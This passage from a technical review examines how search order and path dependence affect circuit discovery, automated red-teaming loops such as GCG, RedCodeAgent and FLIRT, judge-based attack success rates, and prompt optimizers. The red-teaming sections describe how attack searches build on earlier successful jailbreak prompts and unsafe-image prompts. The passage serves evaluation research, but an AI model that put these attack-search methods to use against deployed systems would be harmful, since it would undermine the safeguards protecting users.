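The task in that paper is copying. A model receives a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to produce the next word. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

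Each run used a fresh sample of words, so the differences between runs show data dependence, not order dependence. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a condition appeared in all three of its circuits, yet the circuits performed about equally well on each other's test data.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which might suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently. To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, these extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by about one point. So the extra edges were useful, but they weren't specific to the condition they came from.

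In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

The most direct evidence comes from the full, unpruned models. At the last word, the researchers copied a model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and the results were almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. If the full model processes both kinds of word in the same way, the differences between their circuits probably come from the search.

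To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

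*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the variation to greedy pruning in a redundant network, where small differences in the data determine which of several interchangeable edges ACDC keeps. The paper does not rule out that a model has several independent routes to the same answer, and says that testing this would require ablating multiple circuits.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The copying circuits overlapped by 37% to 80% on average, depending on the model, although nobody had forced them to differ. There is good evidence that they share a mechanism. Circuits A and B in GPT-2 differ much more, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the two circuits pass the same information between components. The model fails when either circuit is removed, which suggests that A and B are not fully independent but does not show that they work in the same way.

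### Whether a circuit needs to be unique

A third position is that uniqueness may not matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what a model will do and helps people control it, even if other explanations do so equally well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

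Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation. If uniqueness does matter, they think stricter tests could help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

The practical view is reasonable when the aim is to predict behaviour, provided that researchers test the circuit on the kinds of input they care about. Two circuits that agree on one set of prompts may disagree on another. Controlling behaviour requires more than finding a circuit that can produce it, because other parts of the model may produce it too. For example, trying to disable the IOI behaviour by cutting the last edge of the three-edge core would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

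## Automated red-teaming loops that build on their own earlier finds

Automated red-teaming has no complete list of candidates to test, unlike a circuit search, which can test every edge once. Most tools start from a few prompts and build on whatever succeeds, so what they find late in a run depends on what they found early. This affects measurement, because researchers use the attack success rate to compare models and want it to reflect the model rather than the path one search happened to take.

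The order of steps can affect what a red-teaming search finds when the search edits a prompt token by token, handles requests one after another, or reuses successful prompts as examples.

### Editing a prompt token by token

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) attaches a string to a request and replaces the string's tokens step by step. At each step it uses gradients to find promising replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It computes the gradients for the current prompt, so each replacement it keeps changes which replacements look promising next.

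Suppose a search minimizes a loss that starts at 10. Replacing token 1 lowers it to 6 and replacing token 2 lowers it to 7, but replacing both gives 9. A first-improvement search that tries token 1 first stops at 6, and one that tries token 2 first stops at 7. Best-improvement search reaches 6 either way. GCG is closer to best-improvement, but it tests a random sample of replacements, so its path depends more on the random seed than on the order of a list.

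Repeating a run takes a lot of compute. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put one default GCG run at 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single request.

They also point out that the loss is a poor stand-in for harm. GCG's loss measures how likely a model is to start its reply with a set phrase of agreement, but the model can produce the phrase and then continue with a safe answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared outputs from different stages of several searches and found no clear link between the stage and how harmful people rated the outputs. People rated only outputs that an automated judge had already flagged, so later stages might still produce flagged outputs more often.

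### Taking up requests one at a time

Some searches look for a single text that works for many requests. They can start with the first request and add another whenever the text works for all the requests so far. When the search adds the second request, it starts from a text shaped by the first, and one difficult request can keep the search from reaching the later ones. A different order could produce a different text, or let a stalled run finish.

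Other tools attack each request separately but carry lessons from one to the next. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool for testing code agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. The tool stores its successful attacks and, for each new request, retrieves the three that best match, favouring similar requests and short attacks. The memory starts empty, so the tool has fewer past attacks to draw on for early requests.

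Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of order, using 810 requests from 27 risk scenarios. They first ran the scenarios in sequence, without sharing memory between them. They then shuffled all the requests and let the tool use successes from any scenario. A third run used the shuffled order without memory. The table shows attack success rates against two code agents.

| | OpenCodeInterpreter | ReAct |
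|---|---|---|
| Original order, memory within each scenario | 72.47% | 75.93% |
| Shuffled order, memory shared across scenarios | 70.25% | 77.78% |
| Shuffled order, no memory | 61.23% | 68.02% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that order has little impact. The first two rows differ by only about two points, in opposite directions for the two agents, and two independent runs on 810 requests would often differ that much by chance. But they tried only one shuffle, which changed both the order and which memories the tool could use, so the two changes could have had real effects that cancelled out.

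The average success rate can also stay the same while the set of successful attacks changes, just as equally accurate circuits can contain different edges. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, RedCodeAgent succeeded on 82 requests where all the comparison methods failed. The averages don't show whether it would have succeeded on the same 82 if the requests had come in a different order.

The memory raised success by 9 to 10 points when the order stayed the same. These figures are more trustworthy than most in red-teaming because scripts checked, in an isolated environment, whether the code had done the damage.

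### FLIRT and its update rules

FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) is the clearest case of a loop that feeds on its own finds. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, used it mainly to test image generators:

1. A language model receives an instruction and four example prompts, and writes a new prompt.
2. The image generator turns the new prompt into an image.
3. Two classifiers check the image. If either labels it unsafe, the prompt counts as a success.
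4. An update rule determines whether a successful prompt replaces one of the four examples, and the loop starts again.

People wrote the first four examples by hand. Mehrabi and colleagues compared four update rules:

- **First in, first out:** The new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest example drops out. After four successes, none of the original examples are left.
- **Last in, first out:** The new prompt replaces the most recent addition. Three of the original examples stay for the whole run.
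- **Scoring:** The new prompt replaces whichever example gives the list the highest total score, or none if no swap would raise the score.
- **Combined:** The new prompt replaces the most recent addition, but only if this raises the score. If the list goes several rounds without a change, the next success replaces the most recent addition anyway.

More exactly, the scoring rule compares the current list with every list that one swap can produce, and picks the list X that maximizes

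Score(X) = Σ λᵢ Oᵢ(X),

where each Oᵢ measures an objective and λᵢ is its weight. In the main experiments the only objective was effectiveness, which adds up the classifiers' scores for the examples in the list. The rule then amounts to dropping the lowest-scoring example if the new prompt scores higher.

A made-up case shows how arrival order affects each rule. Examples S1 to S4 score 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and S4 is the most recent. Two successful prompts then arrive, first N1, which scores 0.95, and then N2, which scores 0.75.

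| Rule | List if N1 arrives first | List if N2 arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | S3, S4, N1, N2 | S3, S4, N2, N1 |
| Last in, first out | S1, S2, S3, N2 | S1, S2, S3, N1 |
| Scoring | N1, S2, S3, N2 | N2, S2, S3, N1 |
| Combined | S1, S2, S3, N1 | S1, S2, S3, N1 |

Only the last-in, first-out rule ends with different examples. The first-in, first-out rule would too if the run were longer, because it keeps only the latest four successes. The scoring rule always keeps the four highest-scoring prompts so far, whatever order they arrive in, though their positions in the list can differ. Mehrabi and colleagues note that the order of examples affects a language model's output, but they did not shuffle the list to measure how much.

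In a real run, earlier finds affect later ones. Once N1 is on the list, the language model writes its next prompt from different examples, and N2 may never appear. All four rules are therefore path-dependent, even those that would give the same result for a fixed set of finds in any order.

### Success and variety under each rule

Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 rounds from three sets of starting prompts, against Stable Diffusion and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety measures. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of generated prompts that produced an unsafe image, and the second is the percentage of prompts that were unique. Both are averages over the three starting sets.

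| Image generator | First in, first out | Last in, first out | Scoring | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.2 / 40.3 | 63.1 / 94.2 | 85.2 / 57.1 | 69.7 / 97.3 |
| Weak safety | 61.6 / 46.9 | 61.3 / 96.6 | 79.4 / 71.6 | 68.2 / 97.1 |
| Medium safety | 54.7 / 66.8 | 49.8 / 96.8 | 90.8 / 30.8 | 56.3 / 95.1 |
| Strong safety | 67.3 / 33.3 | 38.8 / 96.3 | 84.6 / 38.1 | 41.8 / 91.9 |
| Maximum safety | 46.7 / 47.3 | 33.3 / 97.2 | 41.0 / 88.8 | 34.6 / 96.8 |

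Scoring had the highest success in four of the five rows. But the first number counts prompts, not distinct requests, so a loop that repeats one successful prompt gets credit for each repeat.

On the medium version, scoring had about 908 successes per run but wrote only about 308 different prompts. Last in, first out had about 498 successes and repeated itself only about 32 times, so at least 466 different prompts succeeded. For someone who wants a list of weaknesses, the rule with the lower success rate did better. The ranking reverses on the standard model too, where at least 670 different prompts succeeded under the combined rule and at most 571 under scoring. (Two different prompts may still expose the same weakness.)

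The loop can collapse almost completely into repeating a small set of prompts. When Mehrabi and colleagues used another language model, BLOOM, to write the prompts, the scoring strategy reached 86.6% success on the weak-safety version, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, or about 39 in a run of 1,000.

Another method tested chooses its examples from a pool of 1,000 generated prompts and doesn't update them afterwards. At least 97% of its prompts were unique, but only 14% to 34% succeeded. Adding a diversity objective to the scoring rule increased variety and reduced success, giving results between these extremes. The objective also makes arrival order matter more, because a prompt's value then depends on which others are already in the list.

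### The effect of the starting prompts

The starting prompts had a large effect on the success rate. Its standard deviation across the three starting sets ranged from 1.9 to 31.5 points, depending on the rule and the image generator. Averaged over the five generators, the standard deviation was about 8 points for scoring, 15 for the combined rule, 19 for last-in-first-out and 22 for first-in-first-out.

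Last in, first out keeps three of its four starting examples, so the variation in its results is unsurprising. First in, first out discards all four, yet its results varied slightly more. The starting examples may still matter through the finds they lead to. However, Mehrabi and colleagues appear to have run each rule once per starting set, so these figures also include variation from the random seed.

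Another of their experiments suggests that results depend considerably on the seed. To imitate classifier errors, they flipped a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the safety labels. The success rates under first in, first out were 39.0%, 72.6% and 39.6%, respectively. Flipping 10% of the labels can't directly move a measured rate by more than 10 points, and there is no reason for 10% noise to help when 5% and 20% do not. The most likely explanation is that the runs followed different search paths.

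The success rate also depended on wording. With the scoring rule and the standard model, one starting set gave a 93.2% success rate. Rewording its examples lowered this to 79.3%, and rewording the instruction too lowered it to 69.5%. The scoring rule's success rate still exceeded 40% when none of the starting examples produced an unsafe image, and it exceeded 90% when two did.

A text-based search shows a similar effect. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) mutate prompts and keep those that expose a weakness or add variety. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the search found 47 confirmed weaknesses across all six categories when it started from curated prompts, but 35 across five categories when it started from random ones. When Wei and colleagues kept the curated prompts but dropped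 the requirement to cover every category, the search still found 44 weaknesses, but in only two categories.

### Newer tools with a memory

Newer tools store more than a list of examples. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a record of how often each attack method has worked and how much computation it used. A language model uses this record to choose methods for the next request.

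Early luck can distort such a record. Suppose two methods each work on half of all requests, but on their first attempts one succeeds and the other fails. A tool that always chose the method with the better record would never try the second again, even though it works equally often. AutoRedTeamer does not follow such a strict rule, so the effect should be milder, but the order of requests still determines what the record contains at each point.

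*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) goes further and lets an AI coding agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks. The tool runs each new version for a fixed time, keeps it if the score rises and otherwise reverts to the previous version. The agent also writes notes after every cycle. These notes remain after a revert, so a rejected edit can still influence later ones.

A program's score depends partly on the programs that came before it. Success makes up 60% of the score and novelty 10%. Novelty measures how many prompts differ from those of the last three cycles, so the same program can score up to 0.10 lower if it follows similar programs, which may be enough to get it rejected.

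The published loop also compares each score with the previous cycle's score. Taken literally, this makes a version easier to accept after a low-scoring cycle. If one version scores 0.70 and the next scores 0.50, the loop reverts to the first, but it would then accept a third version that scores 0.60. The actual code may compare each score with that of the last version it kept, which would avoid this.

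Going back to an earlier point can make a search less greedy. The red-teaming agent in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) can abandon one line of conversation and try another while keeping what it learned. Each saved transcript follows a single line, so a reader can't see how many others the agent tried first.

These designs give reasons to expect order effects but provide no measurements of them. The shuffle in RedCodeAgent is still the most direct evidence about the effect of request order.

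### Noise in the success rate

An order effect of two points would be hard to detect, because other sources of noise are much larger. Beyer and colleagues examine several:

- **Sample size:** Many safety datasets have only 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.
- **Implementation:** They ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable choices of details such as the number format and the token filter. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.
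- **Judges:** They compared two popular judges on more than five million outputs. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

They accept that small datasets can still reveal large effects, and that other fields have made progress with flawed measures. Both points are fair, but neither helps when the difference between two searches is small.

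Judge errors can also make equally safe models look different. If an attack's true success rate is α, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. In their example, the true rate is 50% for two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless outputs from one system, and 76% and 16% from the other.

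*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, automated judges were often little better than guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain requests, and 58% on another's. Agreement between judges did not make a verdict reliable, because they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

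The near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases, not to all outputs, because people labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy for judges to classify. The difficult cases still matter a great deal, since a search reports the outputs that a judge flags.

The paper is less clear about how many of the flags were wrong. It lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts fit its statement that the most harmless rating was the most common. If the counts are right, nearly four in five flags were false.

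Gautam and colleagues found that judges following their first set of instructions confused discussion of a harmful topic with actual help. New instructions raised precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, from 66.5% to 91.3% on average across three human-labeled datasets, but the share of harmful outputs that the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

### How stopping at the first flag creates false successes

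Suppose a model gives only harmless outputs and a judge wrongly flags 5% of them. The search makes up to 20 independent tries at each request and stops at the first flag. The chance that all 20 outputs pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over many requests, the search would therefore report an attack success rate of about 64%, and every reported success would be a judge error.

The chance of at least one false flag in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ, where f is the judge's false-positive rate.

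| Tries | 1% of harmless outputs flagged | 5% of harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Now suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge catches all of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the search reports a success on about 71% of requests. If the search always ran all 20 tries, only about 18% of requests would produce a harmful output. It finds one for only about 12% because it often stops at a false flag first.

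Real tries are not independent. If the judge's mistakes cluster on a few requests, the overall false-success rate will be lower than 64%. But a loop that learns from flagged outputs can raise it. Once a false success becomes an example, the next prompts tend to produce similar outputs, and the judge may repeat its mistake. The search can then overfit to its judge, much as a prompt optimizer can overfit to its validation examples. The random label flips in the FLIRT experiments don't test this, because they don't favour any particular kind of output.

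*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison that included Best-of-N, an attack that samples responses to slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in these experiments. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

That correction is rough because it assumes each success is based on a single flag. If a quarter of flags are correct and their errors are independent, four flags on the same request give a 68% chance that at least one is correct. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

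### Why one failed run is weak evidence of safety

A search that follows a poor path can miss weaknesses and so make a model look safer than it is, whereas false flags make it look less safe. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a certain weakness, and one run would find that weakness 40% of the time if it exists. If the run doesn't find it, the chance that the weakness exists is still 37.5%.

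If 20 independent tries all produce harmless outputs and the judge makes no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% per try, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty steps along one path are weaker evidence, because each step starts from the one before. A fresh start can explore a different route, but the number of restarts needs planning.

Red-teaming methods can miss successful attacks when they get only one attempt. Guo and colleagues gave four comparison methods up to three rounds per request instead of one, and the methods' success rates rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. Scripts checked whether the attacks succeeded, so false positives from a language-model judge can't explain the increase.

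Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests on which an earlier study had reported 31% success against Llama 2 7B Chat with one response each. They sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request, and a judge flagged at least one response for 83% of the requests. The judge was different from the earlier study's, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, so 83% is not a good estimate of how dangerous the model is. But the result does show that a success rate can be low largely because few responses were sampled.

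Results also depend on which language model writes the prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues tested three against the maximum-safety image generator, keeping the scoring rule and starting prompts the same. The success rate was 36.2% with GPT-Neo, 38.0% with BLOOM and 77.1% with Falcon. Someone who had tried only GPT-Neo and BLOOM would have thought the generator much safer.

Developers can also train a model to resist a particular kind of search. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, which was trained against GCG. It resisted similar searches fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the whole prompt.

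## Prompt optimization by successive edits

Prompt optimizers repeatedly edit the instructions for judges, safety classifiers and assistants, keeping the edits that raise the score on a small set of examples. Because each edit builds on earlier ones, separate runs can end with different prompts. Researchers can check how much this matters by testing the final prompts on new examples.

### The edit-and-keep loop

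*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes a general loop that covers many existing tools. In each round, language models critique the current prompts and write k edited versions of each. A selection rule then uses scores on separate validation examples to pick at most W prompts for the next round.

With W = 1 the search is greedy, and with a larger W it is a beam search, which develops several prompts in parallel. In the greedy version that Acharya and colleagues tested, the best new prompt replaces the old one even if it scores worse. Their method, SPLICE, lets old prompts compete with new ones, so its best validation score can never fall.

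Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, use a stricter test in OpenJarvis, a system for running an AI assistant on a user's own hardware. A stronger cloud model groups the assistant's failures into clusters and proposes edits to its prompts, tools, settings or model weights. The search accepts an edit aimed at cluster c only if

G_c(S′) > G_c(S), and G_d(S′) ≥ G_d(S) − ε for every other cluster d,

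where S is the current setup, S′ is the edited one, G is the score on held-out examples and ε is one percentage point. Like ACDC's threshold, this limits the damage from each step but not the total.

### Where order enters

**The starting prompt** can determine where a search ends. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran several optimizers on seven tasks, first from deliberately weak prompts and then from competent ones. The optimizers included GEPA, which evolves a pool of prompts by reflecting on their errors, and the paper's own method, ESPO. The table shows test accuracy in percent, both as an average over the seven tasks and for one of them, PUPA, which asks for replies that protect private information.

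| Optimizer | All tasks, weak start | All tasks, strong start | PUPA, weak start | PUPA, strong start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 62.6 | 1.6 | 48.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 44.0 | 65.2 | 1.6 | 48.2 |
| COPRO | 50.9 | 65.9 | 54.3 | 55.6 |
| GEPA | 70.9 | 71.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| ESPO | 74.7 | 75.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

On average, the starting prompt made a 21-point difference for MIPROv2 and almost none for GEPA. But on PUPA, GEPA did worse from the better starting prompt. It made no progress from a prompt that scored 48.2%, but reached 58.8% from one with an instruction to refuse to answer. The gap is much larger than GEPA's usual spread between seeds on this task (2.3 points), although both scores come from single runs.

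**The order of training batches** determines which errors the optimizer sees first. Liu and colleagues consider an optimizer that reads three errors per round from a set of 20 errors of five types. After about 15 rounds, it has a 95% chance of having seen every type. Until then, its edits respond only to the types it has seen. ESPO reads all the errors at once, which removes this source of variation.

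Acharya and colleagues varied how many past critiques the optimizer received. With the last ten instead of the last five, the final prompt scored 2.4 points lower on the validation examples, and the search stopped after about 5 steps instead of 13. They suspect that a long record ties the optimizer too closely to its earlier directions. On test data, the difference in score was only 0.5 points.

The order in which the optimizer edits parts of the prompt matters even when the edits don't overlap. SPLICE divides a prompt into blocks such as the role, the objective and the output format. Rewriting two blocks gives the same text in either order, but the optimizer may not accept both rewrites. Suppose a safety classifier gets 21 of 30 examples right. A narrower definition of "unsafe" raises this to 24, and an instruction not to flag doubtful cases raises it to 23, but using both makes the classifier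 too lenient and gives 22. The optimizer keeps whichever edit it tries first and rejects the other, because adding it would lower the score.

*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records which examples each edit fixed and which it broke, and passes this record to the model that writes the next edit. Later edits can then repair damage from earlier ones, which a plain greedy loop has no special means of doing.

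The method also uses order on purpose. To choose which prompt to edit next, it usually puts the training examples in a random order and drops the prompts that fail the first example, then those that fail the second, and so on. If prompt P solves examples 1 and 2 and prompt Q solves only example 3, the method chooses Q whenever example 3 comes first, which happens a third of the time. A rule that always picked the prompt that solved the most examples would never choose Q, and the search could lose the only prompt that solves example 3.

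The order of worked examples in a prompt can directly change the model's answers. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues showed that the same few examples gave nearly the best accuracy then known in some orders and did little better than guessing in others. They tested GPT-3 and similar models, so the size of the effect may be very different in current ones.

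SPLICE can reorder blocks as an edit, but its seeded experiments do not isolate the effect of any kind of order, because the seed sets both the batches and the order of the data, and the language models' random sampling also changes from run to run.

### How far apart separate runs end

*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports high instability in TextGrad, an optimizer that rewrites prompts in response to written feedback. Across three seeds on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the "variance" at the final step reached 20.8%.

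The 20.8 figure concerns accuracy on validation data, but it is unclear whether it is a variance or a standard deviation. The accompanying plot shows standard deviations. If 20.8 is a standard deviation in percentage points, the three runs were very far apart. For example, two could have tied, with the third 36 points below them. If it is literally a variance, the standard deviation is only 4.6 points.

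Their test results are easier to interpret. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation over three seeds when the training and test problems came from the same dataset. DLPO is their modified version of TextGrad.

| Dataset | TextGrad | DLPO |
|---|---|---|
| BigGSM (longer maths problems) | 55.7 ± 2.5 | 60.2 ± 2.1 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 61.8 ± 17.6 | 86.7 ± 0.2 |
| Object counting | 63.8 ± 2.4 | 94.2 ± 2.0 |

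The severe instability appears on only one of the three datasets. DLPO limits how many sentences can change in one step and sometimes accepts a worse prompt, with probability exp(ΔE/T). ΔE is the change in training accuracy, which is negative for a worse prompt, and T is a temperature that falls during the run, so the search is less greedy at the start. DLPO combines four such techniques, so the table cannot show which of them made the MGSM results consistent across runs.

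Other optimizers show the same dependence on the task. Liu and colleagues tested six methods on seven tasks, with three seeds each and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering the questions. GEPA's standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the task. Ma and colleagues ran GEPA with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a task that involved sorting words alphabetically, GEPA scored 39.3% with a spread of 18.3 points, while their own method scored 58.2% with a spread of 1.3 points.

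### When restarts gain little

OpenJarvis is the best evidence that a single greedy run can be good enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues repeated the search from scratch and kept the setup that scored best on the held-out examples. The table shows the percent accuracy of an assistant built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Benchmark | One run | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (assistant tasks) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
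| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.0 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| LiveResearchBench (research) | 91.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepResearchBench (research) | 92.5 | 93.3 | 93.6 |

The average gain from five runs was 1.2 points, while the standard deviation between seeds averaged 1.4 points in a separate test. Including PinchBench lowers both averages because its scores had no room for improvement. Without it, the average gain is 1.6 points and the average standard deviation is about 1.9.

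Ordinary variation between runs would produce a gain of this size. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.1 points here. If single runs often got stuck far below the others, restarts should have gained much more.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the edits in the restart experiment, and they list 91.0% for a single run on LiveResearchBench, but elsewhere they give 86% for Claude on that benchmark and 91% for GPT 5.4. The 91.0% baseline may therefore come from the wrong proposer or from an unusually lucky run, so the gain from restarts on this benchmark is uncertain. The other benchmarks still show small gains.

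Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared their greedy search with an evolutionary one that kept a population of setups. Both could make the same kinds of edits, and the greedy search scored 10 points higher on average across three benchmarks, so keeping more candidates doesn't guarantee a better result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of greediness, though, because the greedy search's proposer could change several parts of the system in one step, while the evolutionary version changed one part at a time.

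Acharya and colleagues tested a beam search that kept four prompts at each step. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, its score stayed at about 21% for all 13 steps. When they reserved one of the four places for a prompt with a different parent, the score passed 92% by the fourth step. However, they ran each version with only one seed, and the same change had little or no effect on three other tasks.

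### Gains that vanish on fresh data

A search can also raise the score it optimizes without improving the prompt. Acharya and colleagues tested this on SST-5, a benchmark in which a model rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. The optimizer chose prompts by their accuracy on 300 validation examples, and the team averaged the results over three seeds.

| | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
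|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| Final prompt | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| Gain | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |

Nearly all the gain in validation score came from fitting the particular examples used for selection, so the validation scores alone would make the search look more successful than it was. The starting prompt scored 2.2 points lower on those examples than on the test set, and the final prompt scored 3.6 points higher.

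The standard way to allow for many comparisons helps less than one might hope. For M prompts chosen in advance and scored on n examples, all the measured accuracies are within

√(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n)

of the true ones with 95% probability. With 500 examples, this is 6.1 points for one prompt and 10.3 points for 1,001. But an edit-and-keep loop doesn't choose its prompts in advance, because each round's scores determine which prompts it tries next. Acharya and colleagues derive a bound that allows for this, and it exceeds 24 points, which is too wide to be useful. A separate test set avoids the problem if the search never uses it.

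*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) compared three searches on five small tasks. The first asked a model to improve the prompt once. The second, a random walk, applied five randomly chosen edits in a row and returned the best prompt found. The third was a beam search of width two and depth two. Sentiment and logical inference started at 100% accuracy, so the table shows only the other three tasks. Accuracy on the development examples, which were used for selection, is before the slash, and accuracy on the test examples is after it.

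| Task | Starting prompt | One improvement | Random walk | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Reasoning | 40 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 60 / 50 | 80 / 50 |
| Summarization | 40 / 30 | 40 / 20 | 40 / 30 | 60 / 30 |

Beam search had the best development scores but never beat the random walk on the test data. It also had more chances to score well by luck, because under the published procedure it evaluated 12 edited prompts and the random walk evaluated five. Each task had only five development examples and ten test examples, all written by a language model, so one development example is worth 20 points. The study illustrates how overfitting happens, but it is too small to rank the searches. The single improvement is also a weak test of greedy search because it makes only one edit.

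### Why some searches hold up better

Gains carry over to new data when the starting prompt has many flaws. Liu and colleagues selected prompts on only 30 validation examples, yet ESPO raised average test accuracy from 31.1% to 74.7%, and from 62.6% to 75.9% when the starting prompt was strong. In the SST-5 experiment, by contrast, the starting prompt already scored 56.2% on test data, about as high as the best published methods on that task and model.

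A simple model of selection explains the difference. Suppose the true accuracies of the candidate prompts vary with standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. If both follow a bell curve and the errors are independent, the expected share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is

s² / (s² + e²).

The table gives this share for prompts that are about 75% accurate.

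| Spread in true accuracy (s) | 30 examples | 300 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| 5 points | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 20 points | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

The small percentages are somewhat too low, because optimizers usually score all the candidates on the same examples, which cancels out some of the error. Thirty examples are still far too few to choose between two good prompts, although they are enough to replace a prompt that tells a model to refuse everything.

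To make the final choice more reliable, ESPO draws 20 random resamples from its 30 validation examples and picks the prompt that wins most often. Liu and colleagues' theoretical bound improves with the number of resamples, as if each one added new data. Resampling can show that a prompt's lead is fragile, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of 30 examples. On a tweet classification task, using 20 resamples instead of one raised test accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%, a difference of five tweets out of 500.

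More data also seems to make results vary less between runs. Peng and colleagues optimized prompts on 50 or 100 GSM8K problems and tested them on four datasets. With 100 problems instead of 50, mean accuracy rose and the standard deviation over three seeds fell on all four datasets. On object counting, the standard deviation fell from 13.9 points to 0.6.

Two features of OpenJarvis probably also help. It checks every edit before accepting it, whereas TextGrad, as Peng and colleagues describe it, replaces the prompt even if the new one scores no better. OpenJarvis can also change several parts at once and so find improvements that no single edit would reveal, much as testing pairs of nodes would solve the exclusive-or network. Saad-Falcon and colleagues think these compound edits are why restarts added so little. The studies used different models, tasks and optimizers, so comparing them cannot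 show how much each feature contributes.

### Judges and safety rules

These experiments mostly use general benchmarks such as maths and question answering, so their figures may not apply to safety judges or classifiers. In the closest case, Acharya and colleagues tuned the scoring instructions for six judge models and measured the rank correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings. The judges rated replies for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, not safety.

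The original instructions gave an average correlation of 0.555. Greedy search raised it to 0.610 and SPLICE to 0.674. One greedy run fell to 0.402 after finding a better prompt earlier, which could happen because that version of the search discards the old prompt. These figures come from the same 400 examples used to select the instructions, so the true gains may be smaller. For a safety judge, errors in the training labels would add more noise.

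In a second experiment, Acharya and colleagues tested what an edit-and-keep loop can do to a rule that lowers the score. They added several rules to the SST-5 prompt, one of which told the model to send any review containing "film" or "movie" to a human instead of rating it. The rule applied to 26% of the examples, and the optimizer's score counted every referral as a wrong answer.

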